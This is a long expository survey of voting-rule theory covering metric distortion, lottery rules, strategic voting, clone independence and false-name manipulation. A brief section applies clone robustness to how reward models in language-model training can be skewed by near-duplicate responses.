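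1. Each voter is no farther from a than from her partner's favourite. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most her own distance to b plus the distance from b to her partner's favourite.
2. Everyone is a partner once, so adding up over all voters gives cost(a) ≤ cost(b) + the sum of the distances from b to each voter's own favourite.
3. The distance from b to a voter's favourite is at most her distance to b plus her distance to the favourite, and the second is no larger than the first. The sum in step 2 is therefore at most 2 × cost(b), and cost(a) ≤ 3 × cost(b).

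Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe later found a much simpler rule, Plurality Veto, with the same guarantee. Each option starts with a score equal to its number of first-place votes. The voters then take turns, and each subtracts one point from the option she likes least among those that still have points. The last option to reach zero wins.

In the running example, the scores start at A 40, B 25 and C 35. Suppose the ABC voters go first. They use 35 vetoes to reduce C to zero and the other five to reduce B to 20. The 25 BCA voters then bring A down to 15. The CBA voters remove A's last 15 points and then B's last 20, so B wins.

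B wins whatever the order, because voters can block the other two options. Voters who rank an option last can block it if they outnumber those who rank it first. Sixty voters rank A last and only 40 rank it first, while 40 rank C last and 35 rank it first. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) points out that this is a version of Hervé Moulin's older theory of voting by veto. The rule also gives large groups some of the protection against their worst option that Felsenthal wanted, without separate negotiations over who strikes out which option.

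In other profiles the order does matter. With one AB voter and one BA voter, whoever vetoes first gets her favourite, so the rule violates anonymity. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023), in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, fix this by letting everyone veto at once. Each voter steadily lowers the score of her least-liked remaining option, removing one point in total over the whole process. An option drops out when its score has reached zero and a voter still opposes it. In the running example, A drops out after two-thirds of the time, C after about four-fifths, and B survives to the end. This version keeps the distortion of 3 and satisfies anonymity, neutrality, monotonicity and the majority criterion, among other axioms.

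These guarantees depend on full rankings. If a rule uses only the share of voters who prefer each option to each other one, the lowest distortion it can guarantee without using chance is between 3.1828 and 3.8284, as Lin and Wang (2026) show in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*. The distortion of approval voting has no upper limit if voters may stop approving at any point in their ranking. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026) shows that the limit is about 4.24 if voters are told to approve options from the top of their ranking until the approved ones together hold about 38 per cent of first places in a poll. In the running example, the ABC voters would approve only A, everyone else would approve B and C, and B and C would tie with 60 approvals each.

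### Using chance

In the evenly divided election that gave the limit of 3, a coin toss has an expected cost of n/2, twice the cost of the best option. Researchers therefore conjectured that the best lottery rule would have a distortion of 2, measured by expected cost, but later work showed that no lottery rule can get below 2.1126. Electing a random voter's favourite has a distortion just under 3. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) introduced the first rule clearly below 3, which mixes maximal lotteries with a second rule and achieves 2.753.

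Most of the remaining gap closed in 2026. Frank and Ye independently reached 2.5 with an equal mixture of maximal lotteries and a randomised form of Plurality Veto. Shah (2026) then adapted maximal lotteries directly in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, as did Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. Under a maximal lottery, a random voter prefers any given rival to the drawn option at most half the time. A stable k-lottery makes the comparison harder for the rival. If we draw k options from it, a random voter prefers the rival to her favourite of them at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The winner of the election is a single option drawn from the lottery.

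Two or three draws give a distortion of 7/3. Shah makes the number of draws random and gets 2.1441. Cai and colleagues use a broader family of lotteries and get 2.1248, which is within 0.013 of the lower bound. Both papers credit AI models with much of the mathematics. Shah verified the proofs himself, and Cai and colleagues used a computer to certify conditions their bound depends on.

A lower expected cost doesn't make the actual result safer. After the coin toss, the winner costs either the same as the best option or three times as much, and a group that votes once gets one or the other. These lotteries can also give a chance to options that lose every head-to-head vote. With k = 2, no rival may be preferred more than a third of the time, but 40 per cent of voters in the running example prefer A to both B and C. The lottery must therefore give A some probability, although B is the Condorcet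 winner and a maximal lottery would elect it for certain.

### How much weight the worst case deserves

Because distortion covers every arrangement that fits the ballots, nobody can object that the researchers chose a convenient electorate, as they could with the simulations. But the finite bounds depend on the assumption that a voter's dissatisfaction with an option behaves like a distance. By the triangle inequality, if even one voter is very close to two options, the options must be close to each other, and then no other voter can care much which of them wins. This rules out a club where most members would be happy with either of two venues but one member can't climb the stairs at the more popular one.

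Cai and colleagues reply that a rule with a guarantee across all consistent metrics is unlikely to behave unreasonably, and that they don't aim to model reality with a particular metric. This argument is persuasive for an election between politicians with positions on shared issues, but it doesn't help the club, because its members' costs don't fit any metric.

The rules rank very differently without the metric. A common alternative assumes that each voter's utilities add up to 1. A plurality winner then has at least n/m first places, each worth at least 1/m to the voter, so its total utility is at least n/m². No option can have more than n, so the ratio is at most m². Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule without randomness can achieve a slower order of growth. Plurality Veto does far worse, since its ratio grows with the number of voters, according to *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*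 (2023). That paper also constructs a variant that comes close to the best possible guarantee under both assumptions, which makes it a safer choice for a group that doubts the metric.

The voters' total distance from the winner is also a questionable target, since a low total can still include a few very large distances. This objection has a fairly good answer, but only for targets based on distance. Cai and colleagues cite a proof that a distortion of D guarantees a ratio of at most D + 2 for a wide class of other targets, including the worst-off voter's distance from the winner. For Copeland and the random voter's favourite, *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) proves fairness ratios of 5 and 3, no worse than their limits for total distance. *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (2019) instead judged winners by how many voters find them acceptable, and IRV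 had a worse guarantee than plurality on that measure.

The focus on extreme cases is a more serious weakness. Electing a random voter's favourite has a better distortion than Copeland (3 against 5), yet it would elect A 40 per cent of the time in the running example. Borda and plurality have the same distortion, although Borda clearly beat plurality in most of the simulations. The extreme cases require a large block of voters who are indifferent yet all vote the same way, which is implausible.

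Goyal and Sarmasarkar remove this feature by letting voters make mistakes. In one version of their model, a voter at distance x from X and y from Y ranks X above Y with probability y²/(x² + y²), so a voter equally far from both is equally likely to rank either first. In the arrangement where B's total distance from the voters was 2.33 times A's, about half of the 60 midway voters would then rank A above B, and A would beat B by about 70 to 30. In this version, for large elections, Copeland's distortion is at most 2, and Borda's stays bounded however many options there are. Plurality Veto's distortion grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of options, and the distortion from choosing a random voter's favourite grows at least as fast as the square root.

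This order agrees much better with the simulations, but it depends on an assumption about how voters err. If voters are more accurate than this assumes, Borda's distortion again grows with the number of options. Distortion can also be high when it is averaged over random electorates instead of taken from the worst one. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) draws each voter's utilities independently, without a metric, and finds that every voting rule has high average distortion.

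A rule with low distortion can also fail the Condorcet criterion. Suppose 30 voters rank the options ADBC, 30 BDCA, 30 CDAB and 10 ABCD. D beats every rival by 60 to 40, but no voter ranks it first, so the ten voters who rank it last can block it under Plurality Matching and Plurality Veto. The version in which everyone vetoes at once elects A. A is a poor choice even by the standard of distortion, because its total distance from the voters can be 2.71 times D's, whereas D's is never more than 2.33 times the best option's. A rule with the lowest possible distortion over all profiles can therefore still pick the riskier option on a particular profile.

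Gkatzelis and colleagues note that we can elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and use Plurality Matching otherwise, without raising the worst-case distortion above 3, because a Condorcet winner's distortion never exceeds 3. This change weakens the guarantee only if we know that voters are much closer to their favourites than to any other option. If every voter's favourite suits her perfectly, at a distance of zero, Plurality Matching guarantees a distortion of at most 2, while the worst-case distortion of any Condorcet rule still approaches 3 as the number of options grows.

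## Predicting outcomes when voters are strategic

Most of the averages and worst-case guarantees described so far assume honest ballots. No reasonable rule is strategyproof, so a group also needs to know how often voters could gain by misreporting their preferences, how much information and coordination they would need, and who wins once everyone has adapted. A rule can do well on one of these and badly on another.

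### Compromising and burying

A voter *compromises* when she ranks an acceptable option higher than she honestly would, to keep a worse one from winning. She *buries* a rival when she ranks it lower than she honestly would, to help an option she likes more.

In the running example, eight of the 40 ABC voters can make B win under IRV by ranking B first, a tactic called compromising. The tactic is safe because C still wins if fewer than eight take part, and B wins if anywhere from eight to all 40 do.

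Burying is riskier. The CBA voters would like C to win, but Borda and maximin elect B. Suppose all 35 of them bury B by voting CAB. The Borda totals become A 115, C 95 and B 90, so A, their last choice, wins. Head to head, A now beats B by 75 to 25, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Maximin also elects A, because A's only defeat is the narrowest. A smaller group could not elect C either. Under Borda, B still wins if up to 22 of them bury B, and A wins if more do. Under maximin, the winner changes from B to A at about 20.

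Burying works in other profiles. Suppose 46 voters rank ABC, 44 rank BAC and 10 rank CBA. B beats A by 54 to 46 and wins under Borda, maximin and IRV. If the ABC voters vote ACB instead, A wins under Borda with 136 points to 98 for B and 66 for C. A also wins under maximin, because it loses to B by only 8 votes while B now loses to C by 12. IRV still elects B, because rankings below A don't count while A is in the race.

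### How often a group could gain

Green-Armytage and colleagues call an election manipulable if the voters who prefer some other candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots together. They tested 54 rules on three-candidate elections from six sources, including the German surveys. The table gives results for those surveys. Condorcet-IRV elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the IRV winner otherwise.

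| Rule | Elections no group could manipulate (%) | Lowest possible share won by the best candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IRV | 98.0 | 92.5 |
| Condorcet-IRV | 98.0 | 93.2 |
| Maximin, Kemeny | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Plurality | 77.5 | 67.8 |
| Black | 76.9 | 72.2 |
| Approval | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| Score, using the whole scale | 70.3 | 65.8 |
| Borda | 62.3 | 57.7 |

The last column is the share of elections in which the rule elects the best candidate on honest ballots, minus the share of elections that are manipulable. If voters misreport only when a group can gain by it, this difference is a lower limit on how often the rule elects the best candidate when voters are strategic. The true share may be much higher, because the best candidate often still wins under strategic voting, which can even help her.

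Rules that perform similarly on honest ballots vary widely in how often they can be manipulated. Borda elects the best candidate about a quarter of a percentage point more often than Condorcet-IRV when everyone is honest, but the share of elections in which it is manipulable is 36 percentage points higher. Electing a random voter's favourite is never manipulable, but it finds the best candidate only 52 per cent of the time. Four of the six sources gave very similar results on manipulation. The other two were impartial culture, under which many rules are almost always manipulable, and a one-dimensional spatial model.

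Under some voting rules, a majority that knows the other ballots can elect whomever it wants. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that adding a Condorcet check to such a rule, so that it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, never makes an immune election manipulable. If an election is immune under the original rule, no majority prefers another option to the winner, since that majority could have elected it. Voters who prefer some option X to the winner already rank X above it, so they can't create a majority for X by changing their ballots. They therefore can't make X the Condorcet winner, and the check gives them no new way to elect it.

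With three options, IRV and Condorcet-IRV are manipulable in the same elections, but strategy can have opposite effects under the two rules. In the running example, strategy under IRV changes the winner from C to B, the Condorcet winner. Condorcet-IRV elects B on honest ballots, but if 11 CBA voters bury B by voting CAB, A beats B by 51 to 49. The majorities then form a cycle, and the IRV count elects C. This election counts as manipulable under both rules, although 65 of the 100 voters gain from the strategy under IRV and the same 65 lose from it under Condorcet-IRV.

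*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) explains IRV's resistance with a stronger kind of Condorcet winner. A *super Condorcet winner* has more than 1/k of the first places when the ballots are reduced to any set of k options that includes that candidate. In the 46–44–10 example, B qualifies, with 44 per cent of first places among all three options, 54 per cent against A and 90 per cent against C.

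Suppose a group tries to replace such a winner, B, with A. A must stay in the race until B is eliminated. Until then, the voters who rank B highest among the remaining options all prefer B to A, so none of them belongs to the group. B therefore keeps an above-average share of the votes and can't come last. In the running example, B has only 25 per cent of first places among the three options, so this argument doesn't protect it. IRV is thus most vulnerable to strategy where it already fails to elect a Condorcet winner.

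Durand also uses a model in which each voter holds one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise ranks the options at random. Each rule studied has a critical value of θ. In a large electorate, some group can almost always manipulate the result when θ is below that value, and almost never when it is above. Under plurality with five options, the leading option gets θ + (1 − θ)/5 of the votes, and (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer any given rival to it. The critical value is 3/13, or about 23 per cent, where these two shares are equal.

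*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) extends this to all the standard ranked rules. With five options, the critical value is 0 for IRV, 14 per cent for maximin, 20 per cent for Kemeny, 25 per cent for Copeland and Black's rule, and 50 per cent for Borda. As the number of options grows, the critical value stays at 14 per cent for maximin but approaches 100 per cent for Borda.

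The model is deliberately crude, but it predicted the order of most rules well in 11,215 profiles based on Netflix ratings and 10,044 based on political elections. IRV was manipulable in fewer than 12 per cent of the Netflix profiles, whatever the number of options. Durand produced the political profiles by adding random variation to only 162 originals, so they are weaker evidence than 10,044 independent profiles would be.

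### How much voters need to know

These counts assume that the group knows every other ballot, coordinates perfectly and faces no response from other voters. Durand replies that the counts also measure regret, since voters may find out after everyone votes honestly that they could have got a better result. That is a fair reason to care about the counts, but they still don't predict what voters will do.

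In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki instead used 160 election surveys with about 220,000 voters to calculate how much a voter who is unsure of the result could expect to gain from voting strategically. When voters predict the result fairly well and few others are strategic, the average gain from strategy is about five times higher under plurality than under IRV. The gap widens when voters know less or more of them are strategic.

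Even so, when predictions are precise and other voters are honest, more voters can gain from strategy under IRV than under plurality, though each gains less. The opportunities under IRV tend to disappear as others become strategic. In the running example, once eight ABC voters have put B first, the other 32 gain nothing by joining them. Under plurality, by contrast, each supporter who abandons a trailing candidate gives the rest another reason to abandon her.

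*The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an instant runoff voting election* reports simulations in which a voter is about equally likely to decide the election under IRV and plurality, and suggests that the two rules may offer similar opportunities for strategy. The findings are compatible if an honest ballot is more often the best way to use a decisive vote under IRV than under plurality, because under IRV a vote for an eliminated favourite still transfers to a later choice.

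For committees, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to act as a single strategic voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own utilities and one kind of information about the electorate, such as the first-place totals, the winner under honest voting, or which candidate wins each head-to-head contest. It then output a ranking as its ballot. The researchers measured each network's gain over honest voting as a share of the difference in utility between its best and worst candidates.

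Networks given only the winner of each head-to-head contest learned to manipulate Borda easily. First-place totals were of little use with six candidates, except under plurality. A voter who knew every ballot could gain considerably by manipulating IRV, but the networks achieved only a small part of that gain. Maximin and Split Cycle, another Condorcet rule, were the least manipulable of the eight rules overall. In a two-dimensional spatial model, even the best networks could not profitably manipulate either.

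IRV best resists manipulation by large groups, while maximin does better against a single voter in a small committee. A single voter can change the result only when some count is nearly tied, and IRV's successive eliminations may create more such ties. A committee should therefore give more weight to the results for single voters, while a city should give more weight to those for large groups. But the networks never faced other strategic voters or had to bargain with allies. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) proposes a related test for language models, which also counts attempts to manipulate when no false ballot could help.

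### Who wins once voters have adapted

A set of ballots is an *equilibrium* if no voter wants to change her ballot, given how she expects the others to vote. This excludes very little, because one ballot almost never changes the result of a large election. In 1993 Roger Myerson and Robert Weber proposed a stricter version, in which voters share a prediction of the vote totals, perhaps from polls. Each voter casts the ballot that would serve her best if it decided a close race for first place, and she considers trailing candidates much less likely to be in such a race. In equilibrium, the ballots produce the predicted totals.

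Under plurality, the running example has equilibria that elect each of the three options:

| Close race that voters expect | Who deserts a favourite | Votes for A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 25 BCA voters choose C | 40, 0, 60 | C |
| A against B | 35 CBA voters choose B | 40, 60, 0 | B |
| B against C | 40 ABC voters choose B | 0, 65, 35 | B |
| A against either B or C | 5 CBA voters choose B | 40, 30, 30 | A |

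In the first case, the Condorcet winner, B, gets no votes. Nobody switches from C to B because nobody thinks B can win. In the last case, the Condorcet loser, A, wins. The 60 voters who rank A last would like to unite, but the polls don't show them whether to unite behind B or C. This equilibrium is fragile, since a poll with C slightly ahead would lead B's supporters to switch to C.

*Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer, 2012) finds a more stable form of vote splitting. In its model, the majority voters all want the better of two options but have different private information about which one it is. Splitting their votes reveals that information, so they have a reason to stay split even when this lets the minority win.

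Approval voting largely avoids this problem. Jean-François Laslier showed that, in a large electorate where every vote has a tiny, independent chance of being misrecorded, a rational voter approves every option she prefers to the expected leader, and approves the leader too if she prefers it to the expected runner-up. So if A were expected to lead in the running example, all 60 of its opponents would approve both B and C, and A would lose.

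From this it follows that the leader must be the Condorcet winner:

1. The leader's total is the number of voters who prefer it to the runner-up. The runner-up's total is everyone else, so the leader can be ahead only if a majority prefers it to the runner-up.
2. Every other option's total is the number who prefer that option to the leader. Since this is no higher than the runner-up's total, it is less than half the electorate.
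3. The leader therefore beats every other option head to head.

In the running example, if voters expect B to finish first and A second, B gets 60 approvals, A 40 and C 35, as they expected. This is the only prediction that comes true when voters act on it. When all voters honestly approve only their favourites, A wins and approval voting is manipulable, but here manipulation elects B, the Condorcet winner.

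Laslier's result depends on how voters judge the chance of a close race. In 2010 Matías Núñez published a counterexample in which the number of voters of each type is random. Options that appear together on many ballots then gain and lose votes together, so the closest likely race need not involve the two leading options, and an equilibrium can elect an option other than the Condorcet winner. Francesco De Sinopoli, Bhaskar Dutta and Laslier had already given an example in which sophisticated voters never approve the Condorcet winner. The theorem gives good reason to expect approval voting to work well when polls are reliable, but does not guarantee that it will.

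### Experiments with a divided majority

In *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, Granic (2016) tested plurality, approval voting and Borda with 336 participants in groups of seven. In each group, two participants ranked option W first, three ranked X first and two ranked Y first. All seven ranked Z second, and the four who did not rank X first ranked X last. Z was therefore the Condorcet winner and X the Condorcet loser. Participants earned 100, 80, 60 or 40 units per election, depending on whether their first, second, third or fourth choice won. They voted in three blocks of eight elections, and Granic reshuffled the groups between blocks. Granic told participants everyone's preferences in half the sessions and showed them only the results of past elections in the other half.

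| Rule | Z elected, preferences known (%) | Z elected, preferences unknown (%) | X elected, preferences known (%) | X elected, preferences unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 54 | 9 | 35 | 47 |
| Approval | 75 | 62 | 17 | 24 |
| Borda | 73 | 72 | 7 | 9 |

With experience, participants learned to defeat X under all three rules. Under plurality, however, they rarely learned that Z was the best compromise unless they knew one another's preferences. Nobody ranked Z first, so Z received no votes on honest plurality ballots, and the published results did not show its support. Approval and Borda ballots showed that support from the start.

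Borda's success here doesn't remove the concern about burying, because with these preferences no group of participants could have made its favourite win outright by burying Z. At most, they could have forced a tie between Y and Z. A fairer test would use preferences like those in the 46–44–10 example, where burying benefits the voters who do it.

Bouton and colleagues tested their model in the laboratory. Under plurality, majority voters kept splitting their votes when the minority was small. When the minority was large, every group began by voting honestly and slowly united behind one option. Under approval voting, some participants approved both majority options, and more did so when the minority was larger, though fewer than the theory predicted. Participants made fewer strategic mistakes under approval voting than under plurality, and the majority earned more in every version of the experiment.

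### Which outcomes should count for more

For plurality with reliable polls, outcomes under strategic voting should carry more weight than outcomes on honest ballots, because compromising needs little information and people already do it. Compromising makes plurality elect Condorcet losers less often, but it has a drawback that a comparison of winners doesn't capture. Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that habitual compromising makes it very hard for a third party to challenge two established ones, even when it has the better candidate.

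Honest ballots predict outcomes better when voters know little about one another or have little at stake. Green-Armytage and colleagues suggest score voting for friends choosing a restaurant, where its high average satisfaction matters more than its vulnerability to strategy. Honest ballots also predict outcomes better under IRV and Condorcet-IRV in large elections, because the surveys contain so few manipulable elections that strategy could change the results only slightly.

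Borda is the hardest rule to predict. Widely used rules such as plurality and IRV give voters no reason to bury, so there is little experience of what organised burying would do in a public election. Small committees whose members know one another's preferences can't rely on ignorance to prevent burying, so they should choose maximin over Borda. Borda's small advantage in some simulations exists only while members vote honestly.

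## Guarding against duplicate options and false voters

The strategic voters in the previous section could change only their own ballots. Someone who can add options or vote under several names can change a result without misstating any preferences.

### Copies of an option

Suppose someone adds an option D to the running example and every voter ranks it directly below C. The ballots become 40 ABCD, 25 BCDA and 35 CDBA, and the Borda count gives C 195 points, B 190, A 120 and D 95. C replaces B as the winner, although no voter has changed their ranking of A, B and C, and B still beats every other option head to head. D helps C because the 35 voters who prefer C to B now rank D between them, so each gives C two more points than B instead of one. The 65 voters who prefer B to C still give B only one more point than C.

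Under plurality, copies hurt the option they resemble. If A's 40 supporters split evenly between two versions of A, each version gets 20 first places and C wins with 35. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) cites Oregon's 1934 election for governor, in which two Republicans received 182,442 votes between them and lost to a Democrat with 116,677.

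IRV elects C and Condorcet rules elect B, with or without these copies. But copies can also create a majority cycle. Suppose B comes in three versions that every voter ranks next to each other. 34 voters rank them B1B2B3, 33 rank them B2B3B1, and 33 rank them B3B1B2. Each version loses to another by at least 32 votes. A's worst defeat is by 20, so maximin elects A even though A loses to every other option. A's supporters could therefore gain by proposing variants of B. Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced clone independence in 1987, recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

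Clone independence rules out all these effects. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), IRV was the only rule Tideman examined that satisfied it. He therefore devised ranked pairs to combine clone independence with the Condorcet criterion, though ties between majorities can still cause failures. Split Cycle and Schulze's rule also satisfy both criteria. Schulze's rule compares two options by the strongest chain of head-to-head wins leading from each to the other. A chain is only as strong as its narrowest win.

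Clone independence doesn't settle which of the clones should win. In the running example, IRV elects C rather than its clone B. A stronger axiom, *composition consistency*, requires a rule to give the same result as a two-stage vote that first treats each set of clones as one option and then chooses within the winning set. In the example, the pair beats A by 60 to 40 and B beats C by 65 to 35, so B must win.

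Berker and colleagues show that IRV, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle all fail composition consistency. Ranked pairs satisfies it if one designated voter settles all ties between majorities, but that violates anonymity. They also show how to convert any neutral rule into one that satisfies the axiom. A computer finds the sets of clones in the ballots, including nested sets, and runs the rule in stages. IRV converted this way elects B in the running example. The conversion preserves anonymity and the Condorcet criterion, but it can destroy monotonicity and participation, which IRV already lacks, because new or altered ballots may break up a set of clones.

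Clone independence can be enough for a party that only cares whether one of its candidates wins. An organisation choosing among five drafts of the same policy has much more reason to want composition consistency, because its whole decision is which clone to choose.

### Near-copies

Cloning a candidate used to require another person willing to run. When the options are texts, software can write thousands of versions of one proposal at almost no cost, so vulnerability to clones is now a more serious fault. Organisers can merge exact copies before the vote. Paraphrases are harder to handle because a few voters may rank another option between two versions, which then no longer count as clones.

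In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures how close two options are to being clones by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other. None of 1,070 Scottish local elections contained exact clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. For the closest pair in each election, that share averaged 24 per cent.

No rule that follows the majority when only two options remain can treat near-clones exactly like clones. Delemazure proves this with a profile like 50 ABC ballots, 50 CBA ballots and one ACB ballot. B and C are exact clones because every voter ranks them next to each other, while A and B are near-clones because only one voter ranks C between them.

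1. If A wins, its near-clone B should win once A withdraws, but C beats B by 51 to 50.
2. If B wins, its clone C should win once B withdraws, but A beats C by 51 to 50.
3. If C wins, B should win once C withdraws, but A beats B by 51 to 50.

This requirement is probably too strict, since the voter who separates A from B ranks one first and the other last. Under a weaker version, organisers need only be able to remove at least one of the two near-clones without changing whether either of them, or any other option, wins. With four or more options, IRV, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule violate even this on some profiles, however few voters separate the pair. But every Condorcet rule satisfies it when there is a Condorcet winner, because at least one of the near-clones then loses, and removing that one leaves the Condorcet winner in place.

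Delemazure also used rankings from figure skating judges and from 2,581 panels in which five people ranked four statements. A language model had written the statements from the panel members' opinions, so the statements were often similar. Across the data, the closer two similar options were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result, especially under rules that satisfy Tideman's axiom. The axiom therefore seems a good guide to how a rule handles near-copies, although its guarantee covers only exact clones.

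Near-copies also affect the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the standard method ranks responses by Borda score, which here means how often people prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Language models tend to produce many phrasings of a few answers, so the number of versions of an answer may be a poor guide to what people want.

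We can see the effect by treating A, B and C as responses and the 100 voters as the people comparing them. B wins 62.5 per cent of its comparisons on average, C 47.5 and A 40. Adding four near-copies of B lowers C's average to 39.2 per cent, because C wins only 35 per cent of its comparisons with each version of B, while A's average stays at 40. A then ranks above C, although 60 of the 100 people prefer C to A.

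Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define near-copies by distance. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts should be close together. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one always meets two conditions:

- The two responses receive rewards that differ by at most δ.
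- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

The standard method fails this test. The proposed alternative weights each response by the share of the space nearer to it than to any other response, and multiplies the influence of each comparison by the weights of both responses. In one example, three responses sit at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A near-copy of the third is then added at (0.9,1). The copy gets a weight of 0.395, the original drops to 0.025, and the other two lose at most 0.035 each. If A, B and C started with equal weights, the five versions of B would together have roughly the weight of one response, and C would stay ahead of A.

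Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust if people's rewards change smoothly with distance and the data reflect the population's preferences. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to write the descriptions and simulate people with different interests in food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method but had little effect under the weighted one. The experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is, and simulated people are weak evidence about how real people would choose.

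The guarantee also depends on the measure of distance, and Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide when two responses count as close. An attacker could look for paraphrases that the measure places far apart, since each would keep substantial weight. Avoiding scores altogether is not enough either. Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies, but a near-copy can change the lottery no matter how close it is to the original.

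### Voters with several names

Majority rule does not protect against a person who votes more than once. If one voter prefers A and two prefer B, A's supporter can vote under two more invented identities and make A win. A rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter can gain by casting extra votes under invented identities.

Even a weak form of this requirement is very restrictive. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) considers a voter who can only repeat her own ballot. The weak form requires that repeating it never gives her a better result, and participation requires that it never gives her a worse one, so the result must stay the same. The number of voters with each ranking therefore can't matter. In the running example, such a rule could take into account that ABC, BCA and CBA ballots were cast, but not that there were 40, 25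 and 35 of them.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti conclude that no neutral rule that always elects a single winner can combine the weak form with participation. This does limited damage, because anonymity and neutrality already make ties unavoidable in some profiles. The loss of the vote counts is a bigger problem, and lotteries don't solve it. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified every anonymous and neutral lottery rule that satisfies participation and full false-name-proofness. Each of these rules has some fixed probability of picking an option at random, regardless of the ballots. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and elects one of them if all voters prefer it to the other. If voters disagree, a coin toss decides between the two.

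In the running example, voters disagree about every pair, so each option wins with probability one-third and the 100 ballots have no effect. Even if all 100 voters ranked the options ABC, the most responsive of these rules would elect A only two-thirds of the time, because it would elect B whenever it drew the pair B and C.

With two options, the most responsive rule that gives voters no reason to use false identities elects an option if it has every vote and otherwise tosses a coin. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) explain in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* why extra identities don't help a voter under this rule. If everyone else votes for B, a voter who prefers A can force a coin toss with one vote, and casting more has no further effect. If both options already have votes, the result is a coin toss whatever she does. The drawback is that the rule tosses a coin even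 when A has 100 votes and B has one.

Giving up neutrality helps against false voters in special cases. If a group is choosing a set of items and members judge each item separately, it can include every item that at least one voter wants, or only those that all voters want. A person then gains nothing by voting under extra identities. Either rule might suit choosing items for an agenda, but a single hostile participant could add any item under the first rule and block any item under the second.

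### Limiting false votes

Most groups will want to keep a responsive rule and make false votes difficult. The obvious method is to check identities, but Conitzer and Yokoo warn that many internet users refuse to provide identifying information. The alternatives they discuss also have weaknesses. A CAPTCHA, a test that people pass more easily than software, doesn't stop someone from registering several accounts by hand, and it offers less protection as software improves. A limit on accounts per internet address has to be high, because many people may share one address. Organizers can also look for groups of accounts with few links to established users, but this relies on real users seldom linking to false accounts. Even perfect identification won't stop someone from asking friends who have no interest in the question to vote as she wishes.

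Organisers may not need to check every voter's identity. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, studied checks on selected groups of ballots, where some ballots are discarded if one person cast more than one in a group. The paper works out when such checks remove every incentive to use several names, and includes majority voting as an example.

Making each additional identity costly also helps. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that the first vote is free and each further vote costs *c*, measured as a share of what a voter gains if her favourite wins. With two options that both have votes, the most responsive false-name-proof rule is:

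probability that the leader wins = the smaller of 1 and ½ + *c* × (leader's votes − other option's votes)

One more vote raises an option's probability of winning by at most *c*, so it is never worth buying. In the running example's contest between A and B, B leads by 20 votes, so it is certain to win if *c* is at least 0.025. In large electorates the lead usually exceeds 1/(2*c*), so the rule almost always elects the majority's choice.

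This is much less effective if supporters can share the cost, because each extra vote then benefits all of them. With *c* at 0.025, a rule that also prevents such groups from gaining would elect B only 51 per cent of the time. The cost must also be large relative to the stakes. Software that opens accounts automatically pushes *c* towards zero, and at zero the rule becomes a coin toss again unless everyone agrees.

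A group can instead invite a random sample of people to vote, so that nobody can add a ballot by opening another account. If 60 per cent of a large population prefer B to A, a random sample of 101 has a majority for A only about 2 per cent of the time. The method needs a list of real people, and those who accept should resemble those who decline. If 10 per cent of the names on the list are false, about 10 per cent of the invitations will go to false names, but checking 101 identities thoroughly takes less work than checking a million. Replacing the invited people with a language model that imitates them would undermine the method, because a thousand answers from one model are not independent and may repeat the same errors.

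Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012), in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, consider organisers who can limit false votes but not prevent them, and so need a statistical way to judge whether the outcome is correct. A simpler safeguard is to keep the status quo unless a proposal wins by more than false votes could explain. Suppose at most a share *s* of all votes is false and a proposal gets a share *y*. In the worst case all the false votes support it, so real votes for it make up only *y* − *s* of the total. A majority of real voters is certain to support it only if *y* − *s* is more than half of 1 − *s*, so *y* must exceed (1 + *s*)/2.

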